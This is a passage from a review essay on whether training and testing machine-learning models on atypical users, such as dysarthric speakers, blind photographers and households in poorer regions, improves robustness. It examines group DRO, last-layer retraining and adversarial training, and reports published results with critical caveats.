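A related task, judging how severe a person's dysarthria is, provides more direct evidence against pooling conditions. In *Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech*, Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026) compared a model trained on all conditions together with three models each trained on one condition: cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or ALS. The pooled model had more than twice as many training examples as any of the others, but it did worse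 on all three conditions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 for cerebral palsy, 0.51 for Parkinson's and 0.60 for ALS, while the separate models scored 0.83, 0.72 and 0.79.

The test speakers differed slightly between the models. When Muller and colleagues scored the models on the same speakers, the advantage shrank to 0.11 for cerebral palsy, 0.09 for ALS and 0.01 for Parkinson's. The Parkinson's comparison was a weak test because the shared group included nobody with moderate or severe dysarthria. The researchers also trained each model only once.

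One plausible reason for the difference is that the conditions affect speech differently. Parkinson's disease makes speech quiet and monotonous but mostly preserves the contrasts between consonants until its later stages, while cerebral palsy blurs some of those contrasts early. If learning about one speech disorder doesn't reliably help with another, there is even less reason to expect it to help with traffic noise.

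However, pooling conditions may do more harm in judging severity than in transcription. Clinicians measure severity differently for each condition, so "moderate" can mean one thing for Parkinson's and another for cerebral palsy, and a pooled model learns from conflicting labels. Transcripts don't have this problem, because the correct transcript of "turn on the light" is the same whatever the speaker's diagnosis. Tobin and colleagues' training data covered many conditions, and errors still fell by about a third, but they did not compare this with training a separate recogniser for each condition.

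## Image recognition on photographs by blind people and from poorer regions

Blind people often identify things, such as a tin, by sending a photograph to an app or a volunteer. The photograph may be blurred, tilted or missing half the label. Researchers have tested a hundred models on photographs like these, compared with ten or fewer in the speech comparisons above, so image recognition provides better evidence on the prediction claim. One of the strongest experiments on the training claim also comes from image recognition, and it used pictures with captions in other languages.

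### A hundred classifiers on 8,900 photographs

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, started with 39,189 photographs that blind people had sent to remote helpers. They kept 8,900 that showed at least one of 200 kinds of object from ImageNet. They considered a photograph only if at least two of its five captions mentioned such an object, so sighted people could generally tell what it showed. The researchers then tested 100 classifiers built for ImageNet's categories and counted an answer as correct if it named any of the listed objects in the picture.

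Every model was less accurate than on ImageNet, by 15.7 to 42.3 percentage points and about 36 on average. The most accurate model, VOLO, fell from 87.0% to 57.2%.

Crowdworkers had checked 7,147 of the photographs for flaws. The table shows how much accuracy fell, on average, compared with photographs they had marked as having no flaws.

| Flaw | Photographs | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
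| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 |
| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 |
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 7.5 |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 |
| Rotation | 1,112 | 14.6 |
| Object obscured | 169 | 17.5 |
| Any of these | 5,193 | 10.3 |

These figures are rough. A photograph needed only two of five votes to be labelled flawed or unflawed, and at least 1,995 counted as both. This probably makes the falls look smaller than they are. The last row is also hard to reconcile with the others. Most of the flawed photographs are badly framed, so for the overall fall to reach 10.3 points, the fall for the rest would have to average about 17.6 points, which is more than for any single flaw. Rotation does seem to hurt more than blur, and each of those two figures is based on more than a thousand photographs.

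The gap from ImageNet was 41.9 points on flawed photographs and 31.6 points on unflawed ones, so flaws explain only part of it. Something else about these pictures, such as the objects in them or how those objects appear at home, must account for most of the difficulty.

### What helped, and what did not

Of the hundred models, sixty used methods meant to make them robust, such as training on altered copies of images or on images changed on purpose to fool the model. Ten were trained on much larger datasets, and thirty were standard. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari fitted a line predicting accuracy on the blind people's photographs from accuracy on ImageNet. They then measured each group's effective robustness, which is how far above that line its models' accuracy was on average. It was 0.1 points for the models with robustness methods, −1.3 for the standard models and 3.7 for those trained on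 more data.

The methods built for robustness did almost nothing here, while training on more data helped a little. But more data did not make the models better at coping with flaws. The models trained on more data were only 0.1 points more accurate on flawed photographs than predicted from their accuracy on unflawed ones. Their advantage was about as large on unflawed photographs as on flawed ones, which suggests that it came from recognizing more kinds of objects and scenes.

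The researchers also compared 90 of the models on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with artificial damage such as blur and noise. A model that scored 10 points higher on ImageNet-C scored only about 5.6 points higher on the flawed photographs, or 4.2 points for blurred images alone. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari suspect that developers have tuned their robustness methods to the artificial damage. A developer who relied on ImageNet-C would overestimate how much blind users had gained, though the two scores could still rank the models in much the same order.

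The evidence is mixed on whether performance with atypical users predicts general robustness. The results from the sixty models count against it. If robustness were one general quality, methods that improve it on other tests should have helped at least a little on these photographs. Partial correlation is also symmetric, so if robustness to artificial damage only weakly predicts performance on blind people's photographs, the reverse prediction is weak too. The ten models trained on more data offer some support, because broad training could be a shared cause of better performance with blind users and in other unfamiliar conditions.

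Neither result answers the question, because both are averages over groups. The study had three scores for each of 90 models, which is enough to calculate the partial correlation between accuracy on blind people's photographs and accuracy on damaged images, but its published analysis compares the scores only two at a time. Someone could easily add this calculation, although many of the 90 models may not be independent.

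### Guide canes and bad lighting

A blind person's photograph can be hard for a model to classify because the object is unfamiliar or because the picture is poor. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) separated these two causes. It tested 25 versions of CLIP, which classifies a picture by finding the label whose text best matches it. Average accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on two collections of pictures by blind and low-vision people than on two collections from the web. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst.

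The test on unfamiliar objects used ORBIT, a collection of videos that 67 blind and low-vision people recorded of their own belongings. Some videos show an object alone, and others show it among clutter. CLIP had to choose the right label from 20 options.

| Object | Alone | In clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Used by everyone, such as keys | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Helps blind people, such as a guide dog's collar | 41.8% | 25.8% |
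| Used only by blind people, such as a guide cane | 36.5% | 22.6% |

The published margins of error of 0.1 points are much too narrow, because there were only 55 assistive objects and many images came from the same videos. But a gap of 17 to 28 points is still hard to attribute to chance.

An obvious explanation is that assistive objects are rarer in the training data. Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of three huge datasets used to train such models and found that assistive objects came up 16 to 17 times less often than ordinary ones. Accuracy rose with the size of the training set, but the gap between the two kinds of object stayed roughly the same, presumably because a larger crawl of the web contains more of both.

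They then estimated the effect of each flaw separately, using a logistic regression on whether CLIP was right about each image:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effects of flaws + effect of an assistive object + extra effect when both occur

The last term would be strongly negative if bad lighting or blur did much more harm to pictures of guide canes than to pictures of everyday objects. For objects seen alone, being used only by blind people lowered the chance of a correct answer by 29 percentage points on average, and being partly hidden lowered it by 9. The extra effect of both together was +2 points, so a partly hidden guide cane was about 36 points less likely to be recognised than a fully visible set of keys. Overexposure was the only flaw that did more harm to assistive objects than to other objects.

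Unfamiliar content and poor image quality are therefore largely separate problems that add up, so removing one leaves the other in place. Massiceti and colleagues showed this by giving CLIP five example pictures of each object. The gap between assistive and ordinary objects shrank from 17.1 points to 2.1 for objects seen alone, but only from 25.1 to 14.6 in cluttered scenes. Even 40 examples did not close the gap in cluttered scenes.

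The effect of a flaw also depended on who took the pictures and which collection they were in. Blur lowered performance by 11 points in ORBIT but by only 1 point in the photographs that Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari used. Bad framing even seemed to help in ORBIT, because people began each video with the camera close to the object, which made the object easy to recognise but left part of it out of the picture.

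Blind people's wording can also differ from the training data. CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate when the label gave an object's colour than when it gave its material, as in "plastic cup". Blind people often describe things by touch, but the training captions mentioned colours about four times as often as materials. A test with labels written by sighted people could easily miss this fault. It supports the detection claim better than blur does, because a developer can blur pictures without help from blind people.

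### Reading the label on a tin

Newer models can write a description instead of choosing from a list. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on 1,859 photographs of packaged products taken by blind people. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, because knowing that a packet contains a granola bar isn't enough for someone with an allergy. Four researchers checked the captions by hand, without knowing which model had written them.

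| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Poor framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1 identified the product in 74.9% of all the flawed photographs, and Molmo in 36.1%. The researchers had removed pictures that people could not identify, so the rest contained enough information to recognise the product. Most products were common groceries and toiletries, which the models recognised easily in good pictures, so poor quality was enough to cause errors on familiar objects. ORBIT, by contrast, had shown large errors on unfamiliar objects even without clutter. However, the good and bad photographs show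 different products, which could explain some of the difference in accuracy.

Llama and Molmo did equally well on unflawed photographs and about equally well on blurred ones, but Llama identified 39 of the 55 rotated products and Molmo only 19. So even within one group of atypical users, a model's score on one difficulty can be a poor predictor of its score on another.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may well do better. Such improvement would probably narrow the gap before closing it, because GPT-4.1 had almost no room left to improve on clear photographs but still got about a quarter of the flawed ones wrong.

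### Does progress reach poorer regions?

People in poorer countries can also be atypical users, because most training images come from North America and Europe. A stove in a rural kitchen may look nothing like the stoves in ImageNet. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on two collections of photographs of household objects from around the world. DollarStreet has about 38,000 photographs from 54 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six regions.

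Better models did better on both kinds of photographs, but they improved slowly. For each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet, a model gained about 0.53 points on DollarStreet, which contains photographs from people's homes. It gained much more, 1.44 points on average, on three popular robustness tests, which use drawings and objects in odd positions.

Accuracy on ImageNet explained 93% of the variation in accuracy on DollarStreet, and 74% to 90% of the variation on the three robustness tests. This counts somewhat against the claim that performance on atypical users predicts robustness, because accuracy on photographs from poorer homes adds little to a forecast based on ImageNet accuracy.

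The gap between regions did not close. On DollarStreet, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European photographs as for African ones, and the difference between the two was more than three times as large for the best models as for the worst. Part of that increase arises because very weak models cannot have a large gap. A model that recognises 10% of European objects, for example, cannot have a gap of more than 10 points. The change is smaller among reasonably accurate models, from an average gap of 14.5 points for the older ResNet models to 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, progress on ImageNet did not predict any narrowing of the gap.

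Robustness methods were again disappointing. Richards and colleagues compared five of them with an ordinary ResNet-50:

| Method | Gap on GeoDE (points) | Gap on DollarStreet (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| AugMix | 3.1 | 14.2 |
| CutMix | 4.4 | 16.1 |
| Texture debiasing | 4.7 | 16.2 |
| Deep AugMix | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Anti-aliasing | 5.5 | 13.5 |

Four of the five narrowed the gap on one collection and widened it on the other. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but both collections test nearly the same thing, recognition of household objects in Europe and Africa. If a narrower gap on one does not reliably come with a narrower gap on the other, then neither probably predicts performance in fog.

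Training data had a larger effect. Richards and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, the part that turns features into labels, on DollarStreet. Accuracy on DollarStreet rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the regional gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. On GeoDE, which was not in the training data, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.0% and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

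The improvement on GeoDE seems to support the training claim, since GeoDE has different categories and its photographs came from different people. But the comparison lacks a control. A model retrained on the same number of household photographs from Germany might also have improved a lot, just by adapting to objects like soap and spoons instead of ImageNet's many breeds of dog. The narrower gaps are harder to explain that way.

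### Training on the whole web

Companies usually train models such as CLIP on pictures with English captions, either deliberately or because their filters tend to keep English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured how much this harms performance. They trained SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, either on English image-caption pairs only or on pairs from the whole web, with the other captions translated into English. They trained three copies of each version, each for 10 billion examples, to account for random variation between training runs.

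Training on the global data raised accuracy at recognising landmarks around the world from 43.8% to 49.5%, on DollarStreet from 48.5% to 50.0%, and on GeoDE from 91.8% to 92.8%. Accuracy improved most for poorer households. On DollarStreet, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest, and the global data reduced this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4 points. But accuracy fell on ImageNet, from 70.4% to 68.2%, and on photographs from North American and European homes.

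This counts against a simple form of the training claim, in which more varied data helps everyone. Across more than 40 models, Pouget and colleagues found that higher scores on the standard Western tests tended to come with lower scores on the global ones. But the order of training mattered. A model that spent five-sixths of its training on global data and the last sixth on English data scored 70.3% on ImageNet, essentially the same as the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, two points better than that model. It kept less than half of the gain on landmarks, but with no measurable loss on ImageNet. Training on English data first and global data last gave 49.8% on landmarks but only 67.9% on ImageNet.

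### Translated captions and a gain for everyone

Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) reported a more hopeful result in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*. They began with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web, only about a third of them in English. Developers normally use a model to score how well each caption fits its image, then keep the best pairs. Because that model works best in English, most of the pairs they keep are English. Nguyen and colleagues translated every caption into English before scoring, so a good picture of a Turkish waterside house was no longer discarded because of its caption's language. Most of the selected pairs then came from other languages.

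The researchers trained a new CLIP model on each selection. They tested each model on ImageNet, six shifted versions of ImageNet (which include sketches and objects against unusual backgrounds) and GeoDE, as well as on a set of 38 tasks that includes all of these.

| Training selection | Pairs | ImageNet | Shifted tests | GeoDE, worst region | 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0m | 28.3% | 23.6% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
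| Original captions | 25.6m | 31.6% | 26.0% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| Same images, captions translated | 25.6m | 30.4% | 25.2% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Selected after translation | 25.6m | 32.9% | 27.5% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| Second and fourth rows combined | 51.2m | 33.6% | 28.0% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

The second and fourth rows are close to the fair test of the training claim described at the start. Both models had the same design, settings, number of pairs and amount of training, but the second of the two was trained on a selection with more pictures from outside the English-speaking web. It did better on photographs from Africa, and also on ImageNet, which is mostly Western, and on sketches, which have no obvious connection to language.

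Nguyen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Translation alone made the model worse (third row), so the benefit came from choosing different pairs. The combined selection is larger, but an equally large selection of original captions did significantly worse. The result also held when they used a different model to score the pairs. With ten times as much training, the combined selection's lead over the original captions grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points on ImageNet, and from 2.0 to 2.9 on the shifted tests.

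In the published scores, training on more varied data raised accuracy but gave no noticeable effective robustness on the shifted tests. The researchers list ten models, including the longer runs, and a single straight line predicts each one's accuracy on those tests from its accuracy on ImageNet to within 0.3 points. The models trained on more varied data are further up that line but not above it. Users who send in sketches still benefit, because accuracy on sketches and other unusual pictures went up, but only by about as much as any equal improvement on ImageNet would have brought.

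Calling these pictures data from atypical users is also a stretch. Non-English pairs made up most of the original collection and became rare only because of the filter. Many came from Europe, and only a small fraction were in African languages. Yet in one comparison, accuracy on African photographs rose by 5.5 points, the most of any region, so the pictures that helped African users were mostly not African. This fits the careful version of the training claim, that the variety of the data matters more than whether it comes from a particular group.

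Global data helped on ImageNet here but hurt in *No Filter*, and a shortage of English data is a more likely reason than filtering. Nguyen and colleagues had only 16 million good English pairs, which a model would see eight times each during the shorter training. Adding new pictures from elsewhere helped more than showing the same ones an eighth time. Pouget and colleagues drew on a far larger collection, where a global picture probably replaced a fresh English one. Filtering does not fully explain the difference, because they repeated their experiment with a quality filter and global data still lowered accuracy on ImageNet. If the shortage of English data is the reason, varied data will help typical users most when developers are running out of typical data. An experiment that varied only the size of the English collection could test this.

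### Face recognition

Face recognition has the longest-running public tests of this kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies submit and publishes their errors by age, sex and region of birth. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, the two basic errors have different causes. A false negative, when the system fails to match two photographs of one person, depends strongly on image quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall people at a bad angle. A false positive, when the system matches two different people, can happen even with perfect photographs, and one cause is too few faces from a group in the training data.

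This is much the same as the division between errors on badly lit pictures and errors on guide canes. For a given group, a better camera can reduce the errors caused by bad lighting without changing the errors on guide canes.

Face recognition algorithms have become far more accurate. In *Face Recognition*, a talk in June 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother described "broad durable gains" but listed very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries as remaining causes of error. One algorithm from 2024 failed to find 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose stored photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Error rates also still differ between regions. Another algorithm, using the same threshold for everyone, falsely matched two men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. The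 Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken match.

Whether more accurate algorithms have smaller gaps depends on the algorithm. NIST's large 2019 study, whose summary Explore AI Ethics (2019) reprinted, found that most of the gaps in one-to-one matching also appeared when systems searched a database, but some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives.

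High overall accuracy does not always come with fairness. In 2022 the company Idemia announced that its algorithm was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors in NIST's test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Idemia had reason to choose a flattering measure, but the comparison used NIST's results. It implies that algorithms near the top for accuracy can differ widely in fairness, so a buyer who looks only at overall accuracy could end up with one of the less fair ones.

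NIST's current tables would allow a better answer, since they list each algorithm's accuracy beside the ratio of error rates between its worst and best groups. Even a strong correlation between the two would need careful interpretation, because the groups' false-match rates depend on the threshold the operator sets, and a system that rarely confuses two East Asian women may still fail on a blurred photograph of either.

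## Training methods that favour rare groups or hard examples

Data from atypical users is scarce, so developers also try to make better use of what they have by changing how a model learns from it. Some methods give rare groups more weight during training. Others train on examples deliberately made hard. If the training claim is right, these methods should also help with cases they don't target. A common worry is that improving performance for atypical users will make it worse for typical users.

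### Who pays when a rare group gains

Whether helping a rare group makes a model worse for typical users depends on why the model fails the rare group. One possible reason is that the model is too simple to serve both groups. For example, a hypothetical voice assistant decides that a speaker has finished after a fixed length of silence. With a one-second wait, 3% of typical users' requests go wrong, as do 50% of requests from people who stutter, mostly because the assistant cuts them off. With a three-second wait, only 15% of requests from people who stutter go wrong, but so do 8% of typical users' requests, because some of them lose patience and start again. If 5% of requests come from people who stutter, the longer wait raises the overall error rate from 5.35% to 8.35%. An assistant that could recognise a stutter, and wait three seconds for those speakers and one second for everyone else,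 would have a lower overall error rate than either fixed wait, at 3.6%.

A loss in average accuracy is harder to avoid when the same input has different correct answers for different people. "Let's table the budget" means "let's discuss it now" in Britain and "let's put it off" in the United States. Suppose 90% of an assistant's users are American, the rest are British, and it cannot tell them apart. Always assuming the American meaning gives the highest average accuracy, 90%, but is wrong for every British user. Choosing a meaning at random would raise worst-group accuracy from 0% to 50% but lower average accuracy from 90% to 50%. Using a larger model would not remove this trade-off, but asking users which meaning they intend would.

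If a model does badly on atypical users because it has seen too few examples of them, training on more can help them with very little loss for typical users. Suppose a recogniser's error rate for each group is 3% plus 100% divided by the square root of the number of recordings from that group, and a developer can afford 10,000 recordings in total. With 100 recordings from atypical users, the error rates are 4.0% for typical users and 13% for atypical ones. With 1,000, the atypical users' error rate falls to 6.2%, while the typical users' rate rises by only 0.05 points. If 5% of users are atypical, the average error rate falls from 4.5% to 4.2%. The speech experiment that mixed disordered speech into Google's training data similarly found large gains for one group and almost no loss for the other. Counting the original 100 recordings ten times each would not have the same effect, because it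 adds no new speakers.

The model may also rely on a shortcut that works for the majority. Suppose it has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of photographs show the bird against a matching background. A model that looks only at the background is right on those and wrong on the rest, such as a photograph of a duck in a wood. If it could recognise the birds themselves with 97% accuracy, dropping the shortcut would improve accuracy both on average and on the mismatched photographs. If the birds were hard to see and it could recognise only 90% of them, dropping the shortcut would lower average accuracy by 5 points but raise accuracy on the mismatched photographs from 0% to 90%. Average accuracy would fall only while the backgrounds kept matching this often. If half the photographs were mismatched, the shortcut would be right only half the time.

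### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that supplies 1% of the examples has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Developers have to name the groups in advance and label every training example with its group. In the version by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, each group has a weight, and training repeats three steps:

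1. Measure the model's loss on a few examples from a group.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, in proportion to the group's weight.

For example, suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With a step size of 1, which is large but keeps the arithmetic simple, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The next update to the model therefore gives the second group's loss almost three times as much weight as the first's. The second group's weight grows while its loss is the higher of the two and shrinks once its loss is the lower.

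Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to test this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water, matching the background to the bird in 95% of the training images. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the rare group was blond men. Their third dataset was MultiNLI, called MNLI above. When the two sentences in a pair contradict each other, they often contain words such as "never", so the rare group was pairs that contain such a word but no contradiction.

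They compared group DRO with ordinary training and with a simple form of rebalancing, which draws examples from every group equally often. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0%, 63.7% | 94.9%, 47.8% | 82.8%, 66.4% |
| Rebalanced | 95.1%, 88.0% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 81.2%, 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5%, 91.4% | 92.9%, 88.9% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

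On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points. The average is weighted by the mix of images in the training data, where about 1% show a waterbird on land. If waterbirds on land are the group with the lowest accuracy both with and without group DRO, group DRO would have the higher overall accuracy once these images made up more than about 12% of the total.

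Rebalancing gave most of the benefit on two of the datasets. On MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training on both measures, apparently because it weighted the rare group too heavily at the expense of the others. Group DRO can correct for this during training because it lowers the weight of groups the model already handles well. Sagawa and colleagues also show that for models like neural networks, there may be no fixed set of weights that gives the best worst-group result.

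Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training data. Once the model gets every training example right, all the group losses are close to zero, so reweighting the groups has little effect. With default settings on CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent memorisation, either by penalising large parameter values or by stopping training early. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training, so the penalty helped only when combined with group weights.

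They also chose each model's settings by its worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. For Waterbirds, they had built that set with equal numbers of matched and mismatched backgrounds, and they warn that tuning would probably be harder on a skewed set. A developer with recordings of only forty atypical speakers would have this problem, because the best-scoring settings might have scored best largely by chance.

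### Retraining the last layer

Another method takes less compute. Developers train the model in the ordinary way, keep the features it has learned, and retrain only the last layer on balanced data. This works if the model has learned to recognise both the bird and the background but relies too much on the background.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images and text, training over 10,000 models. In its most realistic setting, the groups were unlabelled, so methods that need group labels used the categories being predicted instead. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% with ordinary training, 64.3% with resampling and 64.5% with group DRO. The two best methods, DFR and CRT, which both retrain the model's last layer, reached 66.2% and 66.1%.

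DFR's most striking result was on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% without group labels. The dataset's design may explain part of this gain. Methods like DFR usually retrain on held-out images, and the held-out images in Waterbirds show each kind of bird equally often on land and water. Retraining on them would make the model rely less on the background, even without background labels. Developers rarely have data in which atypical users are as common as typical ones.

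Choosing when to stop training mattered more than choosing between the better methods. On six of the datasets, picking the version of a model with the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points below that of the best version. Picking by accuracy on the worst category reduced the gap to 1.8 points. Selecting models this way takes almost no extra effort and needs no group labels, so developers could adopt it before trying more elaborate methods.

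However, higher worst-group accuracy can bring more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model flags 100 patients, 60 of them correctly, and another flags 300, 90 of them correctly. If the groups are ill and healthy patients, worst-group accuracy is 60% for the first model (on ill patients) and 77% for the second (on healthy patients), but the share of alarms that are correct falls from 60% to 30%. Yang and colleagues found this kind of conflict in real datasets. A hospital might prefer either model, depending on what happens to flagged patients.

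A model can perform well across groups without equal amounts of training data from each. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* analyses a simplified model with four groups. Equal shares gave an average accuracy across the groups of 92.1%, and the best tenth of the other mixes, some of them very uneven, all reached at least about 91.8%. The paper also derives which group's share to increase first, and recommends using this result instead of equal shares when resampling or retraining the last layer. This is encouraging for developers who can recruit only a few atypical users.

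### Which problems these methods solve

*Change is Hard* tests balancing the training of either the last layer or the features that feed into it. Its most important result for atypical users is that the benefit of balancing depends on the type of problem. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training.

| Problem | Last layer balanced | Features balanced |
|---|---|---|
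| A shortcut linked to the answer | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Some answers are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Some kinds of input are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Some kinds of input are missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The large gains are in the first two rows, but many atypical users belong in the last two. Speech recognisers fail people who stutter because their speech is rare in the training data. These users ask for the same things as everyone else, so neither a shortcut nor a rare answer explains the failure. Treviranus's friend probably belongs in the last row. Retraining a model's last layer is unlikely to help much with a sound or movement that the features do not capture.

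Shortcuts do harm some atypical users. A driving model with a few backward-moving wheelchairs in its training data might still predict direction from the way the chair faces, and retraining its last layer on balanced data could correct that. But researchers have tested these methods mostly on shortcuts, so the reported gains probably overstate how much the methods would help the average atypical user.

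### Larger models

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether larger models, which have more capacity, do better on their worst-performing group under ordinary training. It used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Among pretrained models on Waterbirds, a ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, but size made no clear difference on CelebA. Without pretraining, larger models did no better or worse than smaller ones.

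Pham and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which larger models did worse on rare groups when training gave those groups extra weight. A plausible reason is that a large model can memorise the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and so fit the examples with extra weight, but still classify every new image by its background. Increasing a model's size can therefore help or hurt a rare group, depending on the training method.

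Even the largest of these models are very small by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about today's systems. The findings on pretraining seem more likely to apply to them. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more diverse image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy, which agrees with the results on blind people's photographs.

### Groups that nobody named

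To support the training claim, a method must help more than the group that developers had in mind. Some evidence suggests that the group's definition can be inexact. In a further test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the label for sex and gave group DRO five other labels, including whether the person was wearing lipstick, wearing glasses or smiling. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the label for sex was included and 37.8% with ordinary training. But wearing lipstick is closely correlated with sex in photographs of celebrities. The result therefore suggests that approximate labels can be enough, but leaves open whether unrelated groups gain anything.

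Missing group labels can remove the benefit of group DRO. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that ordinary training had 60% accuracy on the rare images in Waterbirds, and that group DRO did no better when only some of the training images had group labels. Newer methods try to infer the groups. *ProME* (2026) trains without group labels but still uses them to choose the final model, so someone has to know which groups to check.

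Gains can also disappear when the make-up of the named group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested several methods after making such changes to the rare group. On Waterbirds, for example, it changed which species the group contained, and most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a method that had narrowly beaten the paper's own on the original test dropped by about 34.7%. The same could happen at the stroke clinic described earlier if its patients slur more heavily than the people in the training data.

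A test on income data had a better result. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) compared training methods on a population that differed from the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 56% with group DRO, and 61% with a method that also allows for change within each group. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error, but group DRO's advantage over ordinary training is far too large to be chance. So the benefit for named groups can persist even after a fairly large change in the data.

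None of these experiments shows a gain for a group unrelated to the named ones. This result and the failure in *Change is Hard* on kinds of input missing from the training data suggest treating group DRO and its alternatives as ways to serve groups the developer already knows about. Testing with a wide range of people is one way to identify those groups.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses a different worst case, the small change to each training image that most increases the model's loss. An algorithm searches for this change, and the model then learns from the changed image. Each pixel can typically change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice. Models trained this way are much harder to fool, but they usually make more mistakes on ordinary images.

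Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Their example has two categories, +1 and −1, and one strong clue that gives the right category 95% of the time. There are also many weak clues, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the category plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak clue is almost useless, but averaging them all cancels most of the noise and gives the right category 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can shift every clue by 0.06 reverses the weak clues, making their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong clue, which is always +1 or −1, hardly changes.

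In this example, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust:

accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × error rate without an attack

To see why, suppose the strong clue is wrong in five of 100 cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only one mistake, so it must get at least four of those five right by following the weak clues instead of the strong one. The attack makes the other 95 cases look the same as cases in which the strong clue is wrong. The classifier will again follow the weak clues at least four times out of five, but now this will make it wrong, so it will get at most 19 of the 95 right. Relying only on the strong clue would give 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

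The weak clues, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, are useful on average until someone changes them. More data would not remove the conflict, because Tsipras and colleagues built it into the task. In their experiments on real images, however, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially of handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were many.

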